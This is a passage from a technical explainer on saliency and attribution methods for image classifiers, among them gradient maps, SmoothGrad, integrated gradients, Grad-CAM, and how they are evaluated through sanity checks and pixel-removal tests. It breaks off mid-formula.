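However, ordinary classifier training doesn't force the distribution to be realistic. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same quantity to every score, such as ten times the brightness of a corner pixel, doesn't change any probability or classification. But it adds 10 to that pixel's derivative for every class, and the corner may appear bright in every gradient map. Two networks that give identical probabilities for all possible images can therefore have different gradient maps. This is a drawback of differentiating the class score instead of the probability. Simonyan and colleagues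 preferred the score because the probability also depends on the other classes.

Whether sensitive pixels lie on objects in practice is thus a matter for experiment.

### The localisation experiment

Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to enter a 2013 ImageNet challenge task that required finding objects as well as naming them. They used the same network as for the class images. On the validation images, the network's first guess was wrong 39.7% of the time, and all of its top five guesses were wrong 17.7% of the time.

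The task allowed five guesses per image, each with a class and a rectangular box. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) counts a guess as correct only if the class is right and the box overlaps enough with one that people drew around an object of that class. The area the two boxes share must be more than half the area they cover together. For example, a box of the right size passes if it is shifted sideways by less than a third of its width, but a perfect box around a dog's head fails if the head takes up a quarter of the box around the whole dog.

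A map that marks only the head would therefore do badly, and Simonyan and colleagues used the colours of the photograph to extend it. For each of the five highest-scoring classes, they proceeded as follows:

1. Compute the gradient map for the class.
2. Take the pixels above the 95% quantile of the map, meaning the most salient 5%, and fit a model of the foreground colours to them.
3. Take the pixels below the 30% quantile and fit a model of the background colours. The pixels in between play no part in either model.
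4. Divide the whole image into foreground and background with GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm that takes account of how well each pixel fits the two colour models and of whether neighbouring pixels have similar colours.
5. Keep the largest connected region of the foreground and draw the smallest box around it.

For example, if the most salient pixels lie on a dog's brown face, GraphCut can extend the foreground to the dog's brown back and legs, as long as the surroundings are a different colour.

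The method had an error of 46.4% on the test images. According to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, this task had only two entries. The winner, which *OverFeat* (2013) describes, had an error of 29.9%, but its training data included hand-drawn boxes and it learned to predict boxes directly, whereas the maps came from a network trained only on image labels. The maps also did better than the same group's 2012 entry, a detector trained on boxes, which had an error of 50.0% on the same test images.

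The comparison with 2012 favours the maps less than it seems to, because the error also counts images that a system misclassified. The next table separates these mistakes from incorrect boxes. Its last column gives the share of correct boxes among images for which the right class was one of the five guesses. These shares assume that each team classified images as well in this task as in the classification-only task, where the 2013 winner's single network had an error of 15.7%.

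| Entry | Right class not among five guesses | Localisation error | Correct boxes when the class was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford group's detector, 2012 | 27.0% | 50.0% | 68% |
| Gradient maps, 2013 | 17.7% | 46.4% | 65% |
| OverFeat, 2013 | 15.7% | 29.9% | 83% |

By this measure, the gain over 2012 came from the better classifier. Among images classified correctly, the older detector located the object slightly more often than the saliency maps did. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the maps, because the newer network also recognised harder images, in which the objects may have been harder to locate. Still, a correct box in about two thirds of the images is notable for a network trained without object locations.

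The group went back to training on bounding boxes and won the localisation task in the following year's challenge with an error of 25.3%. It used the much deeper networks that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) describe in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*.

### Correct boxes and faithful maps

A success rate of two thirds is hard to interpret without knowing how often a guess would succeed. Objects in this dataset are large, taking up 35.8% of the image in the average category. Dabkowski and Gal report error rates for several methods in a version of the task where the correct class is given, so only the box can be wrong. Their figures are not directly comparable with the 46.4% from 2013 because they used validation images and a later network, GoogLeNet.

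| Method | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 59.7% |
| Box in the centre covering half the image | 46.3% |
| Gradient maps | 41.7% |
| Dabkowski and Gal's trained masks | 36.9% |

The central box is chosen without using the photograph or the network, yet it is correct more than half the time. Gradient maps improve on it by 4.6 percentage points. They contain some information about where the object is, but a rule that does not use the image could also produce most of their correct boxes.

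Another complication is that the boxes in the 2013 experiment depended on GraphCut as well as on the maps. GraphCut uses the photograph's colours, so it could make up for a map that highlighted only a few parts of the object. Simonyan and colleagues did not report what happens when GraphCut starts from a patch in the middle of the image instead of the most salient pixels. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the success was due to the network's derivatives.

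Even a perfect localisation score would not establish faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the network's output depends on. The score compares the map with boxes that people drew without knowing how the network works. In the polar bear example, a faithful map marks the snow and fails, while a map that always marks the most prominent animal passes. A map that correctly shows that the network relies on whiskers also fails, unless something like GraphCut enlarges it. The two standards agree if the classifier relies on whole objects, but people often use the map to find out whether it does.

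Judging maps by eye has the same weakness. Ancona and colleagues observe that people tend to prefer explanations that match their expectations, even when another explanation is closer to what the network does. Someone who sees a bright patch on the dog is likely to conclude that the map is good and the network is sensible, although the map alone supports neither conclusion.

The boxes can also be used to measure how much a classifier relies on an object and how much on its surroundings. Montavon and colleagues describe work that did this by comparing the total contribution of the pixels inside the object's box with that of the pixels outside. A large share outside the box then counts as a finding about the classifier, not as an error of the method. This reading assumes that the contributions are faithful, which has to be tested by other means, such as changing the network and checking whether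 the map changes with it.

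## Why are raw gradient maps noisy, and how do later methods change the calculation?

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with some bright pixels gathered loosely around the object and many others scattered across the image for no visible reason. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) described the match with the regions a person would pick out as rough at best, and considered two explanations. The scattered pixels might be important to the network's decision, in which case the map is faithful but hard to read, or the derivative at one exact image might be a poor measure of importance.

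Scaling also affects how a map looks. A few pixels typically have far larger derivatives than the rest, so a map scaled to the largest value can look almost black. Smilkov and colleagues capped the values at the 99th percentile, which makes the other pixels visible, including the speckle.

### Gradients that change between nearly identical images

Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph by adding random noise too faint for a person to see. They then tracked the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The network classified every image between the two correctly, but the derivatives rose and fell sharply. The pixel could therefore be bright in one image's map and dark in the map of another image that looked the same.

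ReLUs make such jumps possible. The score changes continuously, but its derivatives jump whenever a small change to the image switches a ReLU on or off. In the two-pixel network from the previous section, with x₁ fixed at 1, the gradient is (6, −3) until x₂ reaches 1, (6, −2) until x₂ reaches 2, and (0, 1) after that.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how this irregularity grows with depth because they wanted to know why very deep networks are hard to train. They began with untrained networks that had random weights and took a single number as input, and computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifted gradually from each input to the next, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the derivative at one input gave almost no information about the derivative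 at its neighbour.

They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers the signal passes through, so after ten layers it is about 0.001. The proof assumes that each input switches on half of the ReLUs in every layer and that a quarter are on for both inputs. Only half of the units that are on for the first input are therefore also on for the second. A derivative is a sum over all paths through active units, so each layer halves the share of paths that the two inputs have in common.

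Residual networks, such as ResNet-50, add each block's input to its output, so the signal can bypass the ReLUs. With the usual normalisation of the layers, the correlation then falls only in proportion to 1/√L.

These results hold for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect. The theorem also concerns typical pairs of inputs, while two nearly identical photographs presumably share far more than half of their active units. The theorem gives a reason to expect irregular gradients in deep networks, but it can't predict how speckled a trained classifier's map will be.

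The way a network is trained affects how noisy its gradient maps are. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) compared maps from an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with maps from adversarially trained versions of the same network. The ordinary network produced noisy maps, while the adversarially trained versions produced sparse ones, in which most derivatives are close to zero.

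If the score is linear, an attacker who may change every pixel by up to ε can change the score by at most ε Σ|w_i|, where w_i is the derivative of the score with respect to pixel i. Training against such attacks therefore penalises the sum of the absolute derivatives, and this kind of penalty tends to push many of them to zero. Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer networks, in the limit of unlimited data and width and a vanishing ε. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks such as ResNet-50, although the experiments suggest the same effect.

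Smilkov and colleagues also got cleaner maps from networks they had trained on noisy images, which suggests that much of the speckle is a real property of ordinary networks and not an error in the calculation. The speckle still isn't necessarily informative, because the derivatives can vary widely while the classification stays the same. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) describes the sharper maps of adversarially trained networks as sometimes brittle, so a cleaner map isn't necessarily a stable one.

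### Saturation

The other main complaint is that a gradient can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. A unit is saturated when its output no longer responds to small changes in its input. The example from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that the previous section described in words has the formula

S(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The function's slope is 1 up to x = 1 and 0 after that, because the ReLU then outputs 0. At x = 2, a gradient map would assign x a value of 0, although x is the only input.

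The zero derivative correctly measures sensitivity and is misleading only as a measure of x's contribution. Similarly, if a classifier's "zebra" score stops rising once there are enough stripes, each stripe in a photograph full of them might have a derivative near zero.

### Different rules at the ReLU

One group of methods keeps the single backward pass but changes what happens at the ReLUs. The first, introduced in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), came out at almost the same time as the gradient map. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to see which pattern in an image had activated a particular unit inside a network. They ran the image through the network, set all the other activations in the unit's layer to zero, and sent the remaining one back towards the pixels through a deconvolutional network, which reverses the layers one at a time.

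Simonyan and colleagues compared this procedure with backpropagation and found that the two differ in only one kind of layer:

- At a convolution, both convolve the backward signal with the flipped kernel.
- At a max-pooling layer, both send the signal to the position that held the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus recorded these positions, which they called switches, during the forward pass.
- At a ReLU, the gradient passes the signal where the forward input was positive. The deconvolutional network ignores the forward input and passes the signal where the signal itself is positive.

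Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that the activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a valid reconstruction of them shouldn't be negative either. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) then combined the two rules into guided backpropagation, which passes the signal only where both the forward input and the signal are positive. The table shows all three rules applied to the same three ReLUs.

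| | First ReLU | Second ReLU | Third ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Backward signal | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Deconvolutional network | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first ReLU is on, and raising its output would lower the score. The gradient keeps this negative effect, while the other two rules set it to zero. The second ReLU is off, so a small change to its input has no effect, yet the deconvolutional rule passes on the full signal of 4. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* describes the deconvolutional network as passing signals only through ReLUs that are on. That description fits the gradient instead and conflicts with the formulas in the other papers.

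In the two-pixel network, both weights leading to the output are positive, so the deconvolutional rule never blocks a signal and gives (6, −2) for every image, whereas the gradient depends on which ReLUs are on. In a network without max-pooling, the deconvolutional result depends on the image only through the choice of unit and its activation. Springenberg and colleagues built such a network and found that the deconvolutional method failed to produce recognisable structure for its higher layers, while guided backpropagation gave sharp pictures.

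Guided backpropagation removes the signals that would lower the unit's activation, so there is less to cancel out or clutter the map. But its values are no longer true derivatives, as Springenberg and colleagues acknowledged, so they don't measure how fast the score changes with a pixel. A sharper map is therefore poor evidence that the method is more accurate, and guided backpropagation later did badly in tests of whether a map depends on the learned weights.

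### SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies

SmoothGrad leaves backpropagation as it is and repeats it. Smilkov and colleagues added random noise to the image n times, computed the input gradient for each copy and took the average:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_i ∇S_c(x + ε_i),

where the entries of each ε_i come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked best, and that the maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies. With 50 copies, the method costs 50 backward passes instead of one.

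SmoothGrad's averaging is meant to remove jumps in the gradient that depend on the exact image. The saturating function above has a derivative of 1 at x = 0.9 and 0 at x = 1.1. If σ is 0.5, the averaged derivative is about 0.58 at the first point and 0.42 at the second, so a small step no longer changes the result completely. At x = 2 the average is only 0.02, because few noisy copies land below 1, where the function has a slope. SmoothGrad therefore does little about saturation unless the noise is large enough to reach the sloped part.

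Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the average of the signed derivatives is exactly the gradient of a smoothed score, which is the average score of the noisy copies. This no longer holds if one takes absolute values before averaging. For a pixel whose derivative is 1 in half of the copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the average of the absolute values is 1. Both versions are called SmoothGrad, and they can differ most at the pixels whose derivatives fluctuate.

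Smilkov and colleagues evaluated the method by eye. They inspected 200 random images and found its maps more coherent than those from plain gradients or integrated gradients, especially where the background was uniform. They had no independent record of which pixels mattered, and they noted that the added noise might sharpen maps for some other reason, such as affecting different textures differently.

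SmoothGrad's added noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. If values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.15, a pixel with a value of 0.95 ends up above 1 in more than a third of the noisy copies. No real image has such values, so the average includes gradients at inputs unlike anything in training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these samples and adjusts the sampling to reduce it.

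### Integrated gradients add up the change from a baseline

Integrated gradients deal with saturation by looking at the whole way from a baseline x′ to the image x, and not just at the end of it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced the method, defines the contribution of pixel i as

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂S/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image. The integral is the average derivative along this line, and the factor in front is the total change in the pixel's value.

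For the saturating function with x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the line runs from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which equals the full rise in the score from 0 to 1.

This agreement holds in general because, by the chain rule, the pixels' contributions sum to the total change in the score along the line, S(x) − S(x′). This property is called completeness. In the two-pixel network at (0.2, 1.5), gradient times input gave 0 and 1.5, although the score was 0.5. With a baseline of (0, 0), the unit that depends on x₂ alone is on for only the last third of the line, so integrated gradients give 0 and 1.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, which matches the score.

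A computer replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. For the saturating function, five steps give a contribution of 0.8 instead of 1. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends comparing the sum of the contributions with the difference in scores, and using more steps if they don't match. Each step requires one backward pass. Between 20 and 300 steps were usually enough to bring the sum within 5% of the difference, but a translation network needed 100 to 1000.

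The same paper reports that the method exposed a fault in a network that predicted the activity of molecules. Several atoms received identical contributions although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds. This is better evidence than a map that merely looks right, because the researchers could check the explanation against the architecture.

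Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, which can be divided among the inputs in many ways. Suppose the score is the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and actual values of (1, 3). The first input is smaller all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values, so integrated gradients assigns it the full score of 1. Another method changes one input at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each input 1/2. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* mentions this example and concedes that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

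The paper nevertheless argued that the straight line was the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove that integrated gradients are the only method in a certain class to meet other sets of requirements. One set consists of completeness, linearity, zero contribution for inputs the score doesn't depend on, and a condition relating how inputs' contributions compare to how their derivatives compare. The choice of method then depends on whether the user accepts these requirements, and the user still has to choose the baseline.

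Integrated gradients can also look clearer than a gradient map because the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, which doesn't depend on the network. Smilkov and colleagues warn that, with a black baseline, an edge in the photograph can therefore appear in the map even if the derivatives have no edge there.

### Grad-CAM moves the calculation to a later layer

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) differentiates the class score with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer rather than the pixels. A feature map is the array that one kernel produces, so it records where in the image a certain feature occurs. These late maps tend to represent parts of objects and still preserve their rough positions, which the fully connected layers lose.

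For each feature map A^k with Z positions, the method averages the derivatives to get a weight, then adds up the weighted maps and removes negative values:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

L_c = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k).

Suppose one feature map has a value of 4 at an ear in the top left, and another has a value of 6 at a wheel in the bottom right. If their weights for "dog" are 0.5 and −0.25, the weighted sum is 2 at the ear and −1.5 at the wheel. The final step sets the negative value to zero because the map is meant to show only evidence for the class.

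The backward pass can stop at the chosen layer, so the method takes less computation than a gradient map. The resulting map is coarse. For the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, it had 14 × 14 values, which they enlarged to the size of the photograph. If the photograph is 224 × 224 pixels, each value covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels. The map looks smooth because it has been enlarged, which adds no information about individual pixels inside a block.

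Grad-CAM separates classes well. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly identical maps for the two classes, while Grad-CAM marked the cat for one and the dog for the other. Selvaraju and colleagues also repeated the localisation task with the network VGG-16. Grad-CAM had an error of 46.4%, compared with 51.5% for gradient maps with colour segmentation. Both methods used the same five class guesses. When these included the right class, Grad-CAM's boxes were correct about 60% of the time, and those from the gradient maps about 54%. As in the 2013 experiment, this measures agreement with boxes that people drew, not faithfulness.

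The averaging step can lose information. If strengthening a feature would raise the score at the top of the image and lower it by the same amount at the bottom, the feature's weight is zero and it disappears from the map. Sarpong and Commey describe a later variant, HiResCAM, that avoids this by multiplying each activation by its own derivative, but produces a less smooth map.

Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied the enlarged map by the result of guided backpropagation, which shows details such as a tiger cat's stripes. This combination, Guided Grad-CAM, takes its fine detail from values that aren't true derivatives.

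### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, distributes the output score backwards through the network. It divides the relevance of each unit k among the units that feed into it, giving unit i the fraction a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk, where a_i is the activation of unit i and w_ik is the weight from i to k. The total relevance is meant to stay the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values are shares of the score rather than derivatives of it.

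### Different questions and current use

The methods measure different things, so two of them can disagree without either being wrong. At x = 2 in the saturating function, the gradient of 0 and the integrated gradient of 1 are both correct. The table lists the question each calculation is used to answer and roughly how much computation it requires.

| Method | Question | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
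| Gradient map | How strongly would a small change to this pixel affect the score? | 1 |
| Deconvolutional network | What pattern in the image activated this unit? | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation | Which pixels support this unit, if opposing signals are left out? | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | How fast does the score change with this pixel, on average over noisy copies? | Often 20 to 50 |
| Integrated gradients | How much of the score's difference from the baseline is due to this pixel? | Usually 20 to 300 |
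| Grad-CAM | Which regions contain features that raise the score for this class? | 1, partial |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | What share of the score do the chosen rules assign to this pixel? | 1 |

Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that we can learn about the network from such disagreements only if the methods share the same assumptions, for example about the baseline.

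Most of these calculations are still in use. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* calls plain gradients and integrated gradients especially popular, and the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) teaches the 2013 map alongside Grad-CAM. Sarpong and Commey describe an extension of layer-wise relevance propagation as one of two standard methods for transformers. They still list the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation, but say both fail the test with randomised weights.

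SmoothGrad remains a common way to reduce noise in maps made by other methods. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 noisy copies to smooth maps showing which pixels in a training image influenced a later prediction. Beylier and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to their game-playing agents with 20 copies and a σ of 0.1. They differentiated the activations of an internal layer instead of a class score.

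## Do gradient maps show what a classifier has learned?

Training changes a network's weights, so a map that shows what a classifier has learned must depend on those weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this by replacing the weights with random numbers and checking whether the maps changed. Gradient maps passed, but some more attractive maps failed. Gradient maps have done less well in tests that remove the salient pixels, change the image slightly, or use datasets where the researchers know which region matters.

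### Random weights and random labels

In the main test, Adebayo and colleagues gave random weights to the layer that computes the class scores and computed a new map for the same image. They then worked down through the network until every layer was random, which took 17 steps on Inception v3, a convolutional network for ImageNet photographs. They compared the maps using several measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated.

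- Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random.
- Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when no trained weights were left. For a network trained on X-rays of children's bones, the guided backpropagation maps before and after were almost impossible to tell apart.
- Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave a mixed result. The rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks had become random.

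The outline survives because both of these methods multiply by the image. A photograph multiplied by random numbers still looks like the photograph.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised the wrong labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images while doing no better than chance on new ones. Gradient maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit, so someone looking at the map could easily have mistaken it for a sensible explanation.

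Even plain gradients can outline objects in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues considered a network with a single random 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. In an area of even brightness, the filter gives the same response everywhere, so the ReLUs are either all on or all off and every pixel gets the same derivative. At an edge, some ReLUs switch, so the derivatives there differ from those around them. An object's outline in a gradient map may therefore come partly from the convolutional design.

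### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) showed why guided backpropagation is so insensitive to a network's weights. The proof starts with a randomly weighted network with one convolutional layer, ReLUs and a fully connected layer.

A filter w activates its ReLU at an image patch y only if w · y is positive. Each random filter looks like noise, but the filters that activate on a patch all have a positive component in its direction. If the filters' entries come from a standard normal distribution, the average of these filters has a component of about 0.8 in the direction of the patch and 0 in every perpendicular direction. Guided backpropagation adds up these filters and discards negative signals from the layer above, so only filters with positive coefficients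 remain. Their sum approaches a copy of the patch, and the patches together reproduce the image. The true gradient adds up the same filters, but about half of them have negative coefficients, so the copies cancel and leave noise.

Small filters make this easy. On a colour image, on the order of a thousand 3 × 3 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected network, every unit takes the whole image as input, and even 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional layer with 64 filters.

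In a trained network the recovery is only partial, because the convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges. The choice of class still makes little difference to the guided backpropagation map. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on 10,000 ImageNet images, and the average distance between the maps was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map a great deal but hardly changed the guided backpropagation map.

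### Does a larger change mean a better map?

A map of random static would also change completely whenever the weights or the class changed. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that such a map does almost as well as possible on the structural similarity index, one of the measures from 2018. The index depends on the covariance between the maps before and after the change, which is zero for unrelated noise. Raw gradients fluctuate in a similar way, so some of their success in the test may come from noise.

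Binder and colleagues also argued that a faithful map should not change completely. The test randomises layers from the top of the network down, and while the lower layers keep their trained weights, the layers above can't depend on anything the lower ones don't respond to, such as the surface of a lake if that is the case. Units with large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times those of another group of the same size. When random weights give the stronger group a positive total contribution, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. In residual networks, the signal can also bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a residual network, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones.

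They then ranked the methods by a different test, replacing the 30 most salient regions of an image one by one with patches from a blurred copy. Replacing the regions picked by guided backpropagation or layer-wise relevance propagation lowered the network's confidence much more than replacing those picked by plain gradients. This nearly reverses the ranking from the weight test. Binder and several of his co-authors had also developed layer-wise relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the outcome, but their argument about noise doesn't depend on that method. They recommend using the weight test only as pass or fail.

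Guided backpropagation's failure may also depend on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so maps from a trained and a random network may both mark it. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to such pictures, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what had been added. Both networks were 99% accurate. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation marked the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both methods produced different maps for a random network. They also marked the relevant object when a network had to classify an espresso next to a baboon.

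This evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation can depend on training. It is also compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, because if the trained convolutional layers had learned to filter out the irrelevant object, guided backpropagation would redraw only the relevant one.

Researchers still use the weight test on newer architectures. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the saliency maps of a vision transformer called HiT and finds low similarity between the maps before and after the weights are randomised. The paper takes this as a sign that the maps mark the parts of the image the network uses. The test doesn't establish that, because maps of random noise would also show low similarity.

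### Removing the salient pixels

If a map is faithful, changing the pixels it marks should affect the prediction more than changing others. The deletion test replaces pixels or patches, starting with the most salient, and records the network's confidence after each step. A fast drop, which gives a small area under the confidence curve, is evidence that the map is faithful. The insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the most salient parts first, so a large area is better.

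Both tests have the weakness that an image full of holes is unlike anything in the training set. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.5%. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, and the original network failed because it hadn't been trained on images with holes.

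Their remedy, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the most salient pixels, for example the top 50%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and average the result over five training runs.

They first checked the idea on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly when they didn't retrain the model, which made this ranking look good, but when they did retrain it, accuracy didn't fall until all 12 were gone.

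The next table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks on ImageNet. Lower figures are better for the method.

| Pixels removed in order of | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 69.1% | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 71.6% | 65.9% |
| Signed input gradient | 71.0% | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 41.6% | 11.1% |

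All three basic methods did worse than a random choice, and the results on photographs of birds and food were similar. But the gradient in the table keeps its sign, so pixels with large negative derivatives rank last, whereas the 2013 map uses absolute values. Hooker and colleagues also tested squared gradients, which rank pixels in the same order as absolute values and so give the relevant result for gradient maps. These did only slightly better than random.

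Averaging the squared gradients of 15 noisy copies of each image gave a far better score. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the signed gradients, did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the successful versions removed whole objects instead of scattered pixels, but did not know why.

ROAR also tests a different network from the one that produced the map. Suppose a classifier recognises polar bears by their faces, although every polar bear photograph also contains snow. A faithful map marks the faces. After ROAR removes them, a new network can learn to use the snow, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. A large drop in accuracy is therefore more informative than a small one.

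### The dispute over the holes

Filling the removed pixels with an average colour can still reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical task in which a network has to classify images by whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the same side. A new network trained on the altered images can use the hole's position to classify them, so accuracy does not fall and the good map looks bad.

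They express this with mutual information I(A;B), which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If C is the class, M the shape of the removed area and x′ the altered image, then

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′).

The left side largely determines how accurate the retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixel values, which the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the shape of the hole. The third offsets more of the second when the hole is harder to see in the altered image, and is zero when the hole is obvious. Rong and colleagues therefore fill the holes with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels. Their method, ROAD, needs no retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%. Its rankings of saliency methods also depend less on whether the most or the least salient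 pixels are removed first.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a problem with both methods. Blurring a finished map uses only the map itself, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet in the 2026 version of their paper, a Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81.

The shape of the removed area seems to be responsible. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels and retraining gave an accuracy of 71.0%, while removing a random rectangle of the same total area gave 28.2%. The remaining pixels can largely make up for scattered missing pixels, but not for a missing region that contains the bird. Across the methods tested, the smoothness of the maps alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy. This probably also explains part of the success of squared SmoothGrad,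 whose maps tend to cover whole objects.

Song and colleagues prove the general point with a two-pixel image. Each pixel is 0 or 1, and the label is the value of the first. One map marks whichever pixel the model relies on, so it scores worse when the model relies on the second. Another map always marks the first pixel. This map contains no information about the model, but it scores better because removing the first pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

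In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show how much the replacement still matters in medical work. They trained a vision transformer to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and ran the deletion test with four kinds of replacement. A transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention weights to combine information from them. This makes attention masking possible, which excludes a patch from the computation without painting over it. Ordinary convolutional networks have no direct equivalent. The table shows the area under the confidence curve for three of their methods, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights and gradients across layers.

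| Replacement | Random order | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

All three methods are clearly better than a random order with attention masking, but none is with black patches. The order of the best two also varies, but their confidence intervals overlap, so this matters less than the difference from a random order. The classifier was only 57% accurate on 116 test scans, and the study did not include plain gradient maps. Still, the study shows that a deletion score means little unless it is reported with the type of replacement and the score of a random order.

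### Small changes that alter the map

Smilkov and colleagues had found that random noise too faint to see can change a gradient map. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for a small change to the image that would move the saliency without changing the predicted label. According to *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019), the attack worked on plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, and shifted the saliency to features no person would consider important.

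The mathematics shows why this is possible. A small change δ alters the score by about ∇S · δ, but alters the gradient by about Hδ, where H contains the second derivatives. An attacker can choose a δ for which the first is zero and the second is large. Take the function

S = x₁ + 100x₂x₃

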